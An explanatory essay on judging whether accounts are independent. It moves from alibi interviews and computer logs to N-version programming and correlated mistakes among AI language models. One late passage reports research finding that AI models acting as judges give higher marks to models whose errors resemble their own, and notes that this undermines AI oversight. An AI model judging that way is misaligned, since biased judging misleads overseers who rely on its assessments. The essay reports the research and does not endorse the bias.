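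In the boatyard case, the electronic gate recorded Idris's pass at 8.40. If the investigator tells him this at the start, he can say he lent the pass to a colleague, whether or not he did. The investigator should first ask, before mentioning the record, where he was, where his pass was, and whether anyone else could have used it. If he then says he had lent it out, that supports his account. If he says it was in his pocket at the restaurant all evening, he can't easily blame a colleague later.

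The order matters because a suspect who has seen the evidence can fit a story to it, and their agreement then proves very little. The 2011 paper by Vrij and colleagues describes an experiment in which Hartwig and colleagues tested the technique in 2006. Trained interviewers judged 85.4 per cent of suspects correctly, compared with 56.1 per cent for interviewers who chose their own style. If each group had been equally accurate with guilty and innocent suspects, a verdict of guilt would have had a likelihood ratio of nearly 6 from the trained interviewers and 1.3 from the others.

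The technique can also expose groups of liars. Vernham and colleagues describe an experiment with groups of three in which liars contradicted the evidence, themselves and each other more than honest people did. A liar who suspects that the interviewer knows something may change the story on the spot, and the other members of the group can't know the new version.

The strategic use of evidence probably has the best support of these techniques when the evidence is good, because the meta-analyses mentioned earlier also found that contradictions with evidence separate liars from truth-tellers best. But if the gate's clock was 40 minutes slow, Idris will contradict the record even if he is honest, and an interviewer who waits to reveal the record will only make him look worse.

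### Details that someone could check

An alibi witness may be telling the truth about almost everything. Suppose that Marta ate at the restaurant, but alone, while Idris was at the boatyard. She would know the table, the waiter and the layout of the room, and she could teach these details to Idris. Questions about the restaurant would then test how well he had learned them, so the investigator needs evidence that the two were together.

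Vernham, Vrij and colleagues (2020), in *Applying the Verifiability Approach to Deception Detection in Alibi Witness Situations*, tested a technique for this problem. Liars want to give plenty of detail, because detail sounds honest, but they avoid details an investigator could check. So they are more likely to say they saw some joggers than that they met a named friend at a quarter past nine.

In this experiment, 30 honest pairs walked round a park together and answered questions about it. In the 29 lying pairs, one person did the same walk alone while the other stole £20 from an office. All the pairs had to claim they had been in the park together. They could prepare for as long as they liked, and all the lying pairs did so, but only six of the honest pairs prepared at all. Each person wrote a statement alone, and then the two wrote another together.

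The researchers counted details that an investigator could check to confirm that the pair had been together, such as meeting their tutor or walking past a camera. These made up 32 per cent of the details in honest pairs' statements and 15 per cent in lying pairs' statements, but the two groups' scores overlapped. If the scores in each group followed a bell curve, a cut-off halfway between the two averages would classify about three-quarters of the pairs correctly. An earlier experiment by Nahari and Vrij had classified 88 per cent correctly.

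These percentages come from counting checkable details without checking them. An investigator can then check them by asking the tutor or looking at the camera footage, and a confirmed meeting is much better evidence than any count. The count is most useful for deciding which pairs to investigate first, or when the footage no longer exists. Liars who learn that interviewers count such details can invent a few, but they risk being caught when an investigator checks them.

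### Questioning a group together

Honest pairs in the park experiment gave a larger share of checkable details about being together when they wrote their statement jointly than when they wrote alone. Writing jointly made no clear difference for the liars. In a second experiment, observers who looked for such details detected lies better when they read the joint statements.

One explanation is that people who have shared an experience also share the work of remembering it. One may remember the route and the other the people they met, and each knows what to ask the other. In joint interviews, honest pairs question and correct each other, add details and finish each other's sentences more than lying pairs do. Liars have no shared memory to search, so they tend to recite what they prepared. The Al Qaeda training manual that police in Manchester found in 2000 contained instructions to practise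 answers to likely questions, but on the assumption that interrogators would question members separately.

Some officials already use joint interviews. When British immigration officers suspect a sham marriage, they occasionally interview the couple together after questioning them separately. Israeli detectives sometimes bring suspects together if their separate accounts contradict each other. As with honest witnesses, the separate interviews should come first. In a joint interview, one partner may dominate the other, or a couple may be too frightened to interrupt each other, and an interviewer could mistake their silence for a sign of lying.

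Larger groups might make separate interviews much more informative. In the five-table example, a match between two people favours truth by 4 to 1 if liars have not prepared. Four honest people would all agree only about 63 per cent of the time, but four unprepared liars would do so less than 1 per cent of the time, so full agreement would favour truth by 78 to 1. That falls to about 5 to 1 if six liars in ten would pick the same obvious table. Researchers know little about how larger groups behave in practice, since 15 of the 20 studies in the review by Vernham and colleagues tested only pairs.

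### Lies about opinions

Questions about tables and waiters are no use for detecting lies about what someone believes. In 2009 a man whom the CIA regarded as an informant killed seven of its people in a suicide bombing in Afghanistan. According to Vrij and colleagues, the agency knew he had posted extreme anti-American views online but thought they were part of his cover.

The "devil's advocate" technique is designed to detect lies about opinions. The interviewer first asks for all the reasons behind a person's stated opinion, then asks the person to argue against it. Honest people usually have more to say in favour of what they believe. Liars give their real opinion in the second answer, so their two answers tend to be more alike. In the first experiment, the researchers could use this difference to correctly classify 75 per cent of truth-tellers and 78 per cent of liars. Liars were therefore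 about three times as likely as truth-tellers to be classified as lying.

The technique has also been useful for comparing people with each other. In an experiment with 49 pairs who shared a strong opinion, the partners prepared together and then answered separately. Honest partners agreed more in their reasons for their opinion than in their arguments against it, while lying partners agreed equally on both. Measuring only the overall amount of agreement would have missed this difference. Comparing each pair's agreement on two questions also helps to allow for the fact that some pairs agree more than others about everything.

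*Assessing lying about opinions through extending the devil's advocate interview protocol* (Leal, Vrij and colleagues, January 2026) reports a preregistered experiment with 171 people. Half of the participants first watched an actor argue eloquently for the opinion they were about to express. The results supported the researchers' predictions about how eloquent and passionate people sounded, but not about how predictable their arguments were.

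CREST's *The Devil's Advocate Approach* tells practitioners that the differences are large enough to notice during an interview. That may be too optimistic for a single suspect, because an honest person who has thought carefully about both sides of a question could answer like a liar. The published experiments support each other, but most come from one group of researchers and their collaborators, so any bias in how the group usually chooses topics or scores answers may affect them all. The technique needs tests by other teams, and it cannot show where a suspect was at a given time.

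### From students to suspects

Most of these experiments used students, who had little to lose. In the campus experiment, a convincing liar earned an extra £5. Students who failed to convince an interviewer about the stolen wallet had to write a page about their least favourite school subject. People facing prison will probably prepare more carefully, but they may also be more nervous and make more mistakes. Innocent suspects may be frightened too, so it is hard to say whether higher stakes would make the techniques work better or worse.

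Small samples add more uncertainty. If researchers classify 16 out of 20 pairs correctly, their success rate is 80 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be between 56 and 94 per cent. Choosing the cut-off between honest and lying pairs after seeing the scores will also inflate the success rate.

Vrij and colleagues argued in 2011 that liars should not be able to defeat unanticipated questions by learning about the technique, since the interviewer can always ask something they have not prepared for. This is true of the technique in general but not of any particular question, because a pair who have read about the restaurant experiment can visit the restaurant and memorize its layout. The interviewer can invent a new question, but nobody knows how often honest people would disagree about the answer. One solution is to try the question on a few couples who are known to have eaten there.

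Liars can also describe something that really happened, but at another time. If Marta and Idris ate at the restaurant a week before the fire, they can describe that dinner accurately and change only the date. They will agree about the table, the waiter and the view because they both remember them, as honest people would, and their drawings will match. Only questions about the night of the fire, such as whether a waiter dropped a tray of glasses, could expose them, and the investigator needs a record or another witness to check the answers.

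The proportion of liars among the people questioned also affects how often an accusation is correct. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) points out that experiments commonly use equal numbers of truths and lies. Suppose instead that only ten alibi pairs in a hundred are lying, and that a technique correctly classifies 80 per cent of both lying and honest pairs. It will catch eight of the ten lying pairs but also accuse 18 of the 90 honest ones, so only 31 per cent of the accused pairs will be lying. Someone who believed every alibi would make 10 mistakes instead of 20, but would catch no liars.

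Combining techniques may not solve this, because they may fail for the same reason. Two tests that each favoured lying by 4 to 1 would together favour it by 16 to 1 if they were independent. But an honest pair with poor memories may draw different layouts and also give few checkable details, while liars who describe a dinner they really had last week may pass both tests. Evidence from outside the pair, such as a card receipt or the gate's record, is less likely to share those weaknesses.

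## Computer logs and redundant programs as witnesses, 1978 onwards

A log is a list of entries that a computer adds to as it works. An investigator can check an alibi against the log from the boatyard's gate, for example. Each entry usually gives the time, the device or user involved, and what happened. A log does not depend on anyone's memory, but two machines' logs can contradict each other even if nobody has tampered with either.

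Clock error is one cause. Two machines that never correct their clocks can disagree by seconds within a day, according to the online guide *Time, clocks, and the ordering of events*. A clock that runs 30 parts per million fast gains 2.6 seconds a day, or more than a minute in a month. Delay is another cause. If the gate loses its connection at 8.40 and reconnects at 9.15, the system may give Idris's entry the later time. Entries can also be missing because the disk was full or someone set the system to record only rejected passes. An investigator who finds no entry for 8.40 therefore needs to know whether the gate would have recorded one.

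### Ordering events without trusting the clocks

In *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System* (1978), the computer scientist Leslie Lamport worked out how much of the order of events an investigator can recover without trusting any clock. He defined "happened before" by three rules. If the same process carries out two events, the earlier one happened before the later one. The sending of a message happened before its receipt. And if A happened before B, and B before C, then A happened before C.

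Suppose the boatyard's gate can't open without approval from a security company. When someone presents a pass, the gate's server sends a request to a server at the company's office, which checks the pass and sends back an approval. The two servers' logs contain these times.

| Event | Time in that server's log | After subtracting 3 seconds from the gate's times |
|---|---|---|
| Gate sends request | 8.40.07 | 8.40.04 |
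| Office receives request | 8.40.05 | 8.40.05 |
| Office sends approval | 8.40.06 | 8.40.06 |
| Gate receives approval | 8.40.10 | 8.40.07 |

According to the logs, the office received the request two seconds before the gate sent it. That is impossible, so the clocks must disagree. The gate's clock must have been more than two seconds ahead of the office's, or the request would have arrived before it was sent, and less than four seconds ahead, or the approval would have. If both messages took equally long, the difference was exactly three seconds. The messages show only the difference between the clocks, so they would not reveal an error that both clocks shared, such as both being twenty minutes fast.

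Now suppose a smoke detector, which reports to a third server, logged an alarm at 8.40.06. That server exchanged no messages with the other two, so Lamport's rules don't put the alarm before or after the gate's opening. To find out whether someone came through the gate before the fire started, the investigator needs to know how far the smoke detector's clock was out. If it could have been wrong by two seconds, the investigator can't tell from the logs.

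Lamport also showed how machines can number events consistently with this order. Each machine keeps a counter, adds one for every event, and sends the current number with every message. A machine that receives a number higher than its own raises its counter above that number. An effect therefore always has a higher number than its cause, but an event with a higher number may not have been caused by the lower-numbered one, or even have happened after it.

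### Telling different people different things

Lamport's ordering works if each machine records its messages correctly. A faulty or hijacked machine may record them wrongly or send contradictory reports to different machines. Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982) described this as a problem facing generals of the Byzantine army. A commander sends an order to his lieutenants, who must send each other messages to compare what they heard. Some officers, possibly including the commander, may be traitors. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order he gave.

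Three officers can't manage this if one of them is a traitor. Suppose the commander orders Leo to attack, and the other lieutenant, Theodora, tells Leo she was ordered to retreat. Either Theodora is lying about a loyal commander, or the commander is a traitor who gave them different orders. Leo receives the same messages in both cases, so he has to do the same thing in both. He must attack, because the commander may be loyal. But if the commander is the traitor, Theodora is in the same position with the orders reversed, so she must retreat, and the two loyal lieutenants do different things.

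A third lieutenant makes the problem solvable. The lieutenants tell each other what the commander ordered, and each follows the majority of the three orders. If one lieutenant lies, each of the others still has two true reports and one false one. If the commander is the traitor, the lieutenants are all loyal and pass on what they heard, so they all have the same three orders and make the same decision. Lamport and colleagues proved that, in general, there must be more than three times as many participants as traitors, which means at least four for one traitor and seven for two.

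Digital signatures remove this limit. A signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. If the commander signs his orders, Theodora can't invent an order to retreat. If he really gave her one, she can show it to Leo, and the two conflicting signed orders prove that the commander is the traitor. The lieutenants can agree in advance to retreat in that case. If everyone signs the orders they pass on, the loyal officers can agree no matter how many traitors there are.

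The loyal officers will agree with one another, but they may still be wrong. If a loyal commander has misread his map, they will all obey the same bad order. Adding participants also offers little protection if the faults have a common source. Ten computers can cope with three faulty ones among them, but if all ten run the same program and it contains a mistake, they may all fail together.

### Logs that reveal tampering

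Signatures also help to reveal whether someone altered a log after an incident. The method starts with a hash, a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a text. The same text always gives the same hash, and nobody can feasibly find two different texts that share one. In a chained log, the computer calculates each hash from the new entry and the previous hash. If someone later changes the gate's entry for 8.40, that entry's hash and all the hashes after it change.

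The log's owner could still change the entry and recalculate the rest of the chain. To prevent this, the owner regularly signs the latest hash and gives it to outsiders, who act as witnesses. Suppose that the boatyard's insurer received a signed hash at nine o'clock on the evening of the fire. If the boatyard rewrites the 8.40 entry the next morning, its new chain will not match the insurer's hash. (The insurer's hash is no help if the boatyard changed the entry before nine.)

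A dishonest owner might instead keep two chains from the start, one with Idris's entry and one without, and show one to the police and the other to the insurer. Each chain is consistent by itself, so the police and the insurer have to compare their signed hashes to find the deception. If both have a hash for entry 5,000 and the hashes differ, the owner's signatures prove that there are two versions.

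*PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) applies these principles to networks whose computers belong to organizations that may not trust each other. Each computer logs the messages it sends and receives, and signs hashes of its log. Other computers, called its witnesses, check that all its signed hashes belong to one chain. They then feed the messages it received into a correct copy of its program to see whether it should have sent the messages it did. According to notes on a talk about *PeerReview*, a formula chooses the witnesses to make collusion harder.

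PeerReview's designers also wanted to settle what they call "he-said-she-said" situations, in which two computers accuse each other of failing. *The Case for Byzantine Fault Detection*, an earlier paper by Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, had set out this aim. If one computer complains that another ignored its request, the witnesses can pass on the request themselves. If the accused computer answers, it is cleared. If it does not, the witnesses treat it as suspect but not as proven faulty, because the network may be down.

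Certificate Transparency uses public, tamper-evident logs to protect the web. Websites prove their identity with certificates issued by companies called certificate authorities. Google engineers developed the system after an intruder in 2011 obtained false certificates for Google and other sites from DigiNotar, a Dutch authority that browsers trusted. Major browsers now reject a certificate unless a log's operator has promised to record it, and website owners can search the logs for certificates that nobody at their site requested.

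These logs combine the hashes of their entries in pairs and repeat this with the results until a single hash is left, which the log's operator signs. Anyone can then check that a certificate is among a million entries with about twenty hashes, and can check in a similar way that a newer version of the log has only added entries to an older one. But a browser that sees only one version can't tell whether the operator is showing other people a different one. Observers have to exchange the signed hashes they received to find out, which has been much harder to arrange than the logging itself.

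### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

PeerReview's witnesses can't detect a mistake in the program itself, because the copy they use for checking contains the same mistake. Engineers have tried to get around this by having several people write the program separately, running all the versions, and accepting the majority answer, a method called N-version programming. People who calculated the reliability of such systems usually assumed that the versions would fail independently.

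Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other, and every program had to pass 200 tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested program.

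Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99 per cent of the tests. But two or more failed on the same test far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

| Programs that failed on the same test | Tests expected if independent | Tests observed |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly two | about 126 | 551 |
| Three or more | fewer than 1 | 704 |
| Total | about 127 | 1,255 |

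On two of the tests, eight programs failed. The shared faults that Knight and Leveson analysed all involved programs from both universities, so copying between classmates or bad habits picked up from the same teacher can't explain them.

Some of the mistakes were easy to make. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but can go wrong when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one student tested whether three points lay on a straight line by checking whether the angle at one of them was zero, and forgot that it could also be 180 degrees. That omission made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first program failed in all 37 of the cases where the second did.

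Voting still helped. The average failure rate was 7 in 10,000 for a single program and 4 in 100,000 for a majority vote of three. If the programs had failed independently, the rate for three would have been about one in a million. The actual rate was more than thirty times higher.

### The critics and the reply

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming at UCLA, and several of his former students blamed the result on careless methods. They said Knight and Leveson had used classroom programmers without a common development method and had done too little testing. In UCLA's later experiment, programmers removed 82 faults from six programs before accepting the programs, and only one pair of those faults was identical.

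In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults does not show how often programs fail together. In their own experiment, different faults in apparently unrelated parts of the programs had caused failures on the same inputs. The UCLA papers did not report the data needed to test for independence. Knight and Leveson also pointed out that UCLA's specification was 64 pages long and prescribed many of the calculations, which left programmers less freedom to write different programs.

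Their best evidence was a NASA study of 20 programs, written at four universities using methods close to UCLA's. Those programs did not fail independently either. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991) reported the results. John Kelly, who had been among the critics, was a co-author.

Another critic, Mark Joseph, objected that programs which fail on the same input may give different wrong answers. Knight and Leveson replied that a system whose programs can't agree on an answer has still failed. That is true of a missile interceptor, but an investigator would much rather see accounts contradict each other than agree on something false. The distinction made no difference in this experiment, though. Each program produced 241 true-or-false results, and Knight and Leveson got the same outcome when they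 took the votes on each result separately. Two programs that are wrong about the same true-or-false question must give the same answer, like the witnesses in Laplace's examples who answered yes or no.

Knight and Leveson acknowledged that their experiment had limits. It used one small problem, and 21 of the 27 programmers had less than a year's programming experience outside their degree courses. The experiment shows that having programmers work separately is not enough to make their programs' failures independent, though it does not show how strongly failures would be related in another project.

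### Why separate programmers fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained how this could happen. Some inputs are harder to handle than others. Let θ(*x*) be the proportion of programmers whose programs would fail on input *x*. If two programmers work separately, both their programs fail on that input with probability θ(*x*)². Averaging over all inputs gives:

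P(both fail) = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

If failures were independent, the probability that two programs both fail would be the square of the average θ. The variance of θ measures how much difficulty differs between inputs, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard. If some inputs are harder than others, the programs will fail together more often than independence predicts, even if the programmers never meet.

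Suppose that 99 out of 100 inputs are so easy that nobody gets them wrong, and that one programmer in ten gets the remaining input wrong. Each program then fails on average once in 1,000 inputs. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together once in 1,000,000 inputs. They would in fact fail together once in 10,000, because a program fails only on hard inputs, and on those the other program has a one in ten chance of failing too.

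Such programs are independent once we know which input they received. But an investigator who knows only how often they fail on average may treat their agreement as much stronger evidence than it is. Similarly, if a street was so dark that most people would have misjudged the colour of a car, witnesses could make the same mistake without having spoken to each other.

In one of Eckhardt and Lee's calculations, programs fail on average twice in 10,000 runs, and no input causes more than a tenth of programs to fail. If failures were independent, a majority of five programs would fail together less than once in a billion runs. Because some inputs are harder than others, achieving that rate takes seventeen programs. Eckhardt and Lee also doubted that one correlation coefficient could describe this pattern, and the effective number of sources has the same weakness.

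Adding programs can even make the result worse. If 60 per cent of programmers would get an input wrong, a majority of three programs will be wrong 65 per cent of the time and a majority of twenty-one about 83 per cent. Similarly, asking more of the scholars at Göttingen would not have corrected the mistaken reports that the bareheaded man wore a hat.

Testing may not remove the shared mistakes, because the people who write the tests can overlook the same cases as the programmers. About half of the faults Knight and Leveson found occurred in more than one program, and they suggested that testing might remove unusual mistakes more easily than common ones. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a related trade-off, in which debugging makes each version more reliable but may also make the versions' failures more alike.

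Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that engineers cannot simply test whether extremely reliable programs fail independently. Critical aircraft systems are supposed to fail no more than once in a billion hours. A single computer would take about 114,000 years to run that long, and checking how often two such programs fail together would take far longer. AI has made it cheap to write many versions of a program, and The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have begun experimenting with N-version programming again.

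### Faithful records of false entries

A tamper-evident log can show that nobody has changed an entry, but the entry may have been false from the start. This is true of a shop's accounts and of the transcript of an AI agent's run. The British Post Office prosecuted people based on false entries in Horizon, the accounting system its branches used. Horizon, which came from the technology company Fujitsu, sometimes showed losses that had never happened. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) found that, before the Post Office introduced Horizon in 1999, some Fujitsu employees knew it could show false losses.

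The Post Office nevertheless told courts that the data were wholly reliable. Between 2000 and 2013 it used them to prosecute postmasters and others in England and Wales for theft, fraud and false accounting. Across the United Kingdom, courts wrongly convicted many hundreds of people, and the Post Office wrongly held thousands responsible for losses. Postmasters had begun complaining about false data almost as soon as Horizon arrived. (The inquiry's remaining findings were still delayed in mid-2026, according to Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again*.)

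Because most postmasters are honest, even a rare fault can put more innocent people than thieves under suspicion, as with the tests of alibi pairs. If ten postmasters in 10,000 steal money and Horizon shows a false loss in one honest branch in 500, there will be about 20 false losses and ten real thefts. Comparing a branch's accounts with a spreadsheet that Fujitsu extracted from Horizon will not show whether a loss is real, because a false loss will appear in both.

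A report of giro cheques, which took a different route from Fujitsu's data, exposed a gap in that data for one branch, Apex Corner. At a hearing of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2024), the Fujitsu engineer Gerald Barnes agreed that 13 transactions from March 2008 were missing from the spreadsheets that Fujitsu had supplied for a postmaster's appeal. The postmaster produced the giro cheque report, which listed all 13. According to The Independent, Barnes said it was "highly likely" that nobody would have noticed the gap otherwise. The transactions had become stranded on the branch's computer, and support staff had found them in April 2008 and put them back into the system by hand. A chained log that began at the counter would probably have revealed the gap, but it could not have shown whether the transactions were correct.

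## How often different AI models make the same mistakes

Suppose an investigator gives the records of the boatyard fire to two AI models from different companies, and both answer that a faulty battery charger started it. Both are language models, programs that learn from text to predict which words come next, which lets them answer questions. Their agreement is good evidence only if they seldom make the same mistake. Separate training may not prevent shared mistakes, since Knight and Leveson's programmers also worked separately and their programs often failed together.

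### Questioning a model about its own answer

*LM vs LM* (Cohen, Hamri and colleagues, 2023) adapted cross-examination to language models. An examiner model questions another model about a claim it has made. The examiner can ask follow-up questions for up to five rounds before it judges the claim correct or incorrect. In one example, a model claimed that the Greek god of marriage is Hera. When the examiner asked who the god of marriage was, the model answered Hymenaeus, and the examiner rejected the claim.

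In two of the three set-ups, the model examined its own answers. ChatGPT examined each of its answers to one set of factual questions three times, and the majority verdict rejected 84 per cent of the wrong claims. The published figures imply that it also rejected about 15 per cent of the correct ones, so a wrong claim was between 5 and 6 times as likely to be rejected as a correct one. Asking ChatGPT whether it was sure caught only 36 per cent of the wrong claims.

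This method checks a model's answers against each other, much like comparing Marta's two interviews, so it fails when the false answers are consistent. One model claimed that an octahedron has eight corners (it has six) and gave the same number when the examiner asked again. In about 80 per cent of the cases where the examiner accepted a false claim, the model being questioned had answered at least one question wrongly.

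### Asking the same question many times

Self-consistency, a method from 2022, runs one model many times with some randomness and takes the most common answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports an early result in which 40 runs per question raised a model's score on school mathematics problems from 56.5 to 74.4 per cent. Voting can work even if the model is usually wrong. If 30 per cent of runs give the right answer and no wrong answer appears in more than 10 per cent, the right answer will normally win the vote.

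In later tests, wrong answers often matched each other instead of scattering. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) explains that if a model's most likely answer is wrong, more runs only strengthen the wrong majority.

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers, including many that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 gave to graduate-level science questions with four options. In 77 per cent of cases, at least 40 of the model's 50 answers to a question matched, but the majority answer was wrong in 48 per cent of those cases. GPT-4.1 was wrong in 52 per cent of all cases, so this much agreement was only 1.2 times as likely when the majority answer was right as when it was wrong. In a smaller test of Anthropic's models, this ratio was about 2.3 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 1.3 for the larger Claude Opus 4.7.

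Letting a model reason before it answers may make its mistakes more alike. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compared each model with its reasoning mode on and off, changing nothing else. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers from separate runs were more likely to match with reasoning on. This may be because reasoning removes careless slips, which vary between runs, and leaves misconceptions, which tend to recur.

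### What repetition removes and what it leaves

Numerical estimates show most clearly why repetition has limits. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) gave 15 models Fermi questions, which ask for quantities that people can only estimate, and collected 2.5 million answers. They measured errors in powers of ten, so an answer ten times too high has an error of 1.

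They split each error into two parts. One is the model's average error on that question, which all its runs share. The other is the run's own deviation from that average. On a given question, these deviations were almost exactly independent between runs. If the shared error is *b* and the deviations have variance *s*², the average of *N* runs has an expected squared error of:

*b*² + *s*²/*N*

Suppose the true number is 100,000 and a model's answers centre on a million, with some above and some below. Then *b* is 1. If *s* is 0.3, one run has an expected squared error of 1.09, and the average of thirty runs has 1.003. Averaging cancels the deviations above and below a million but not the error that every run shares, so with enough runs the average settles on a million.

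The real models behaved similarly. Error shared across runs made up about 91 per cent of the error variance for a typical model, so thirty runs were equivalent to about 1.1 independent runs. Averaging thirty runs reduced the error by 1.7 per cent, compared with at least 74 per cent if the runs had been unbiased on each question. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) shows mathematically that giving different prompts to agents built on one model cannot remove an error they all share.

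Fortuna and Bertalanič showed five copies of a model one another's answers and let them revise twice. The spread of their answers fell by 93 per cent, but the shared error hardly changed. An investigator who saw only the final answers would find five accounts that agreed almost perfectly but were about as wrong as before. The models were fairly small and ran without extended reasoning, so larger ones may have less shared error on such questions.

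### Measuring shared error

Different models might have different biases, which would make comparing them more useful than asking one model repeatedly. How often they agree does not show whether their biases differ, because good models agree whenever both are right. Two models that are each right 90 per cent of the time, and whose errors are independent, will both be right on 81 per cent of questions.

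The simplest way to measure shared mistakes between two models is to count how often they give the same wrong answer to questions they both got wrong. If each question has four options, random wrong answers will match a third of the time.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use all the questions and subtract the agreement expected by chance. Their measure is:

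κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two independent models with accuracies *a* and *b*, answering questions with *k* options, would agree with probability *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)/(*k* − 1). If both are right 80 per cent of the time and there are four options, this is about 0.65. If they actually agree on 85 per cent of questions, κ is (0.85 − 0.65)/(1 − 0.65), or about 0.57. A κ of 0 means the models agree as often as independent models would, and identical models that always give a definite answer score 1. The full version of κ uses the probability each model gives to every option, so two models that narrowly prefer different options count as similar.

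A third measure, error correlation, shows whether two models tend to err on the same questions. It can be high even if they give different wrong answers.

Agreement between models is much weaker evidence when they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose two models each answer 80 per cent of four-option questions correctly. If they are independent, an answer they agree on is right 98 per cent of the time (odds of 48 to 1). If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, and they choose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time when both are wrong, an answer they agree on is right 91 per cent of the time (odds of 10 to 1).

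Correlations between pairs of models also do not show how often a whole group fails together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All 67 failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, more than twice as many as a standard statistical model predicted from the pairwise correlations. Correlation was misleading in the same way for the neighbours' reports of an explosion.

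### Hundreds of models on the same questions

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of pairs of models. It used two public leaderboards, one run by the company Hugging Face and the other, Helm, by Stanford University, which publish each model's answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions.

| | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
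| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Matching wrong answers expected at random | 13% | 33% |
| Matching wrong answers observed | 42% | 60% |
| Effect of having the same developer | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
| Effect of having the same base architecture | +7.6 points | not measured |
| Effect if both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 points | +13.5 points |

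Every pair of models on Hugging Face, and 97.5 per cent of pairs on Helm, gave the same wrong answer more often than they would have if they had picked wrong answers at random. The last three rows come from a regression, which estimates the effect of each feature while holding the others constant. On Helm, the models' accuracy had a much larger effect on how often they matched than whether they shared a developer. Choosing two models from different companies therefore gives only limited protection against shared mistakes if both are among the best.

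Some pairs of models were suspiciously similar. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 both got about 22 per cent of the Helm questions wrong, and they gave the same wrong answer to 99.9 per cent of those. Kim and colleagues know of no public connection between the two. An editor who found so many identical mistakes in two manuscripts would assume they had a common ancestor.

In a third test, 20 models rated how well 60 people's résumés suited 30 jobs. The models' departures from human ratings were also strongly correlated, especially among the more accurate models. Having the same developer made no clear difference. The human ratings were themselves judgements.

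Goel and colleagues found the same trend in 130 models, comparing each only with models of similar accuracy from other developers. They also found that models judging free-text answers without seeing the correct ones gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy. Kim and colleagues show that this can happen because a judge marks a wrong answer as right when it would have given the same answer.

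### Results from 2026

Forecasts are a useful test because they can be checked against what happened. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average pairwise correlation of 0.77, or 0.78 after excluding questions whose answers had probably appeared in the training data. By the formula for the effective number of sources, the three models count as about 1.2 independent sources.

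That figure somewhat exaggerates their shared mistakes, because part of each error is bad luck that any forecaster would share. If two people give a fair coin a 50 per cent chance of landing heads, their errors match on every toss, although neither has made a mistake. But the models were much less accurate than the human forecasters on the same website, and all three put the chance of "yes" too high, so they shared real faults too.

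In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 305 multiple-choice questions to 15 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 scored 0.843, below Gemini's 0.905, although at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions.

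Manrique and colleagues attribute the vote's failure to correlated errors, but it was also partly due to weak models. Two of the voting models scored below 0.6. The vote still beat 11 of the 15 models, so it would be a reasonable choice for someone who did not know which model was best. An investigator who knew that Gemini was best on Colombian law should have relied on it instead.

Models also agree with each other when there is no single correct answer to look up. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models classified students' mistakes in 100 mathematics tutoring conversations. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, the models' agreement with each other was between 0.76 and 0.78, but their agreement with human experts was only 0.52 to 0.60.

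Models share errors much more on some tasks than on others. In Spiro's forecasts, the errors of Claude and Gemini had a correlation of 0.74. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), a comparison on 62 tasks, the correlation for that pair was only 0.12, while eight other models had an average correlation of 0.90 with each other. In November 2026, *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* reported a correlation of 0.96 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Flash when the models guessed how strongly various factors predict an outcome. The versions of Claude and Gemini differed between these tests, but the results vary too much for an investigator to apply a figure from one kind of question to another. Even the November test did not use the newest models.

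### Why models share mistakes

Spiro suggests three causes: companies train their models on much of the same public text, adjust them in similar ways to suit human raters, and use similar designs. None of the experiments separates the effects of these causes. There is some evidence for the first cause. Before ChatGPT's release, human forecasters were already too optimistic or pessimistic about much the same topics as the models, which suggests that the models learned these biases from human writing. But Spiro could compare only five topics, so the match could be chance.

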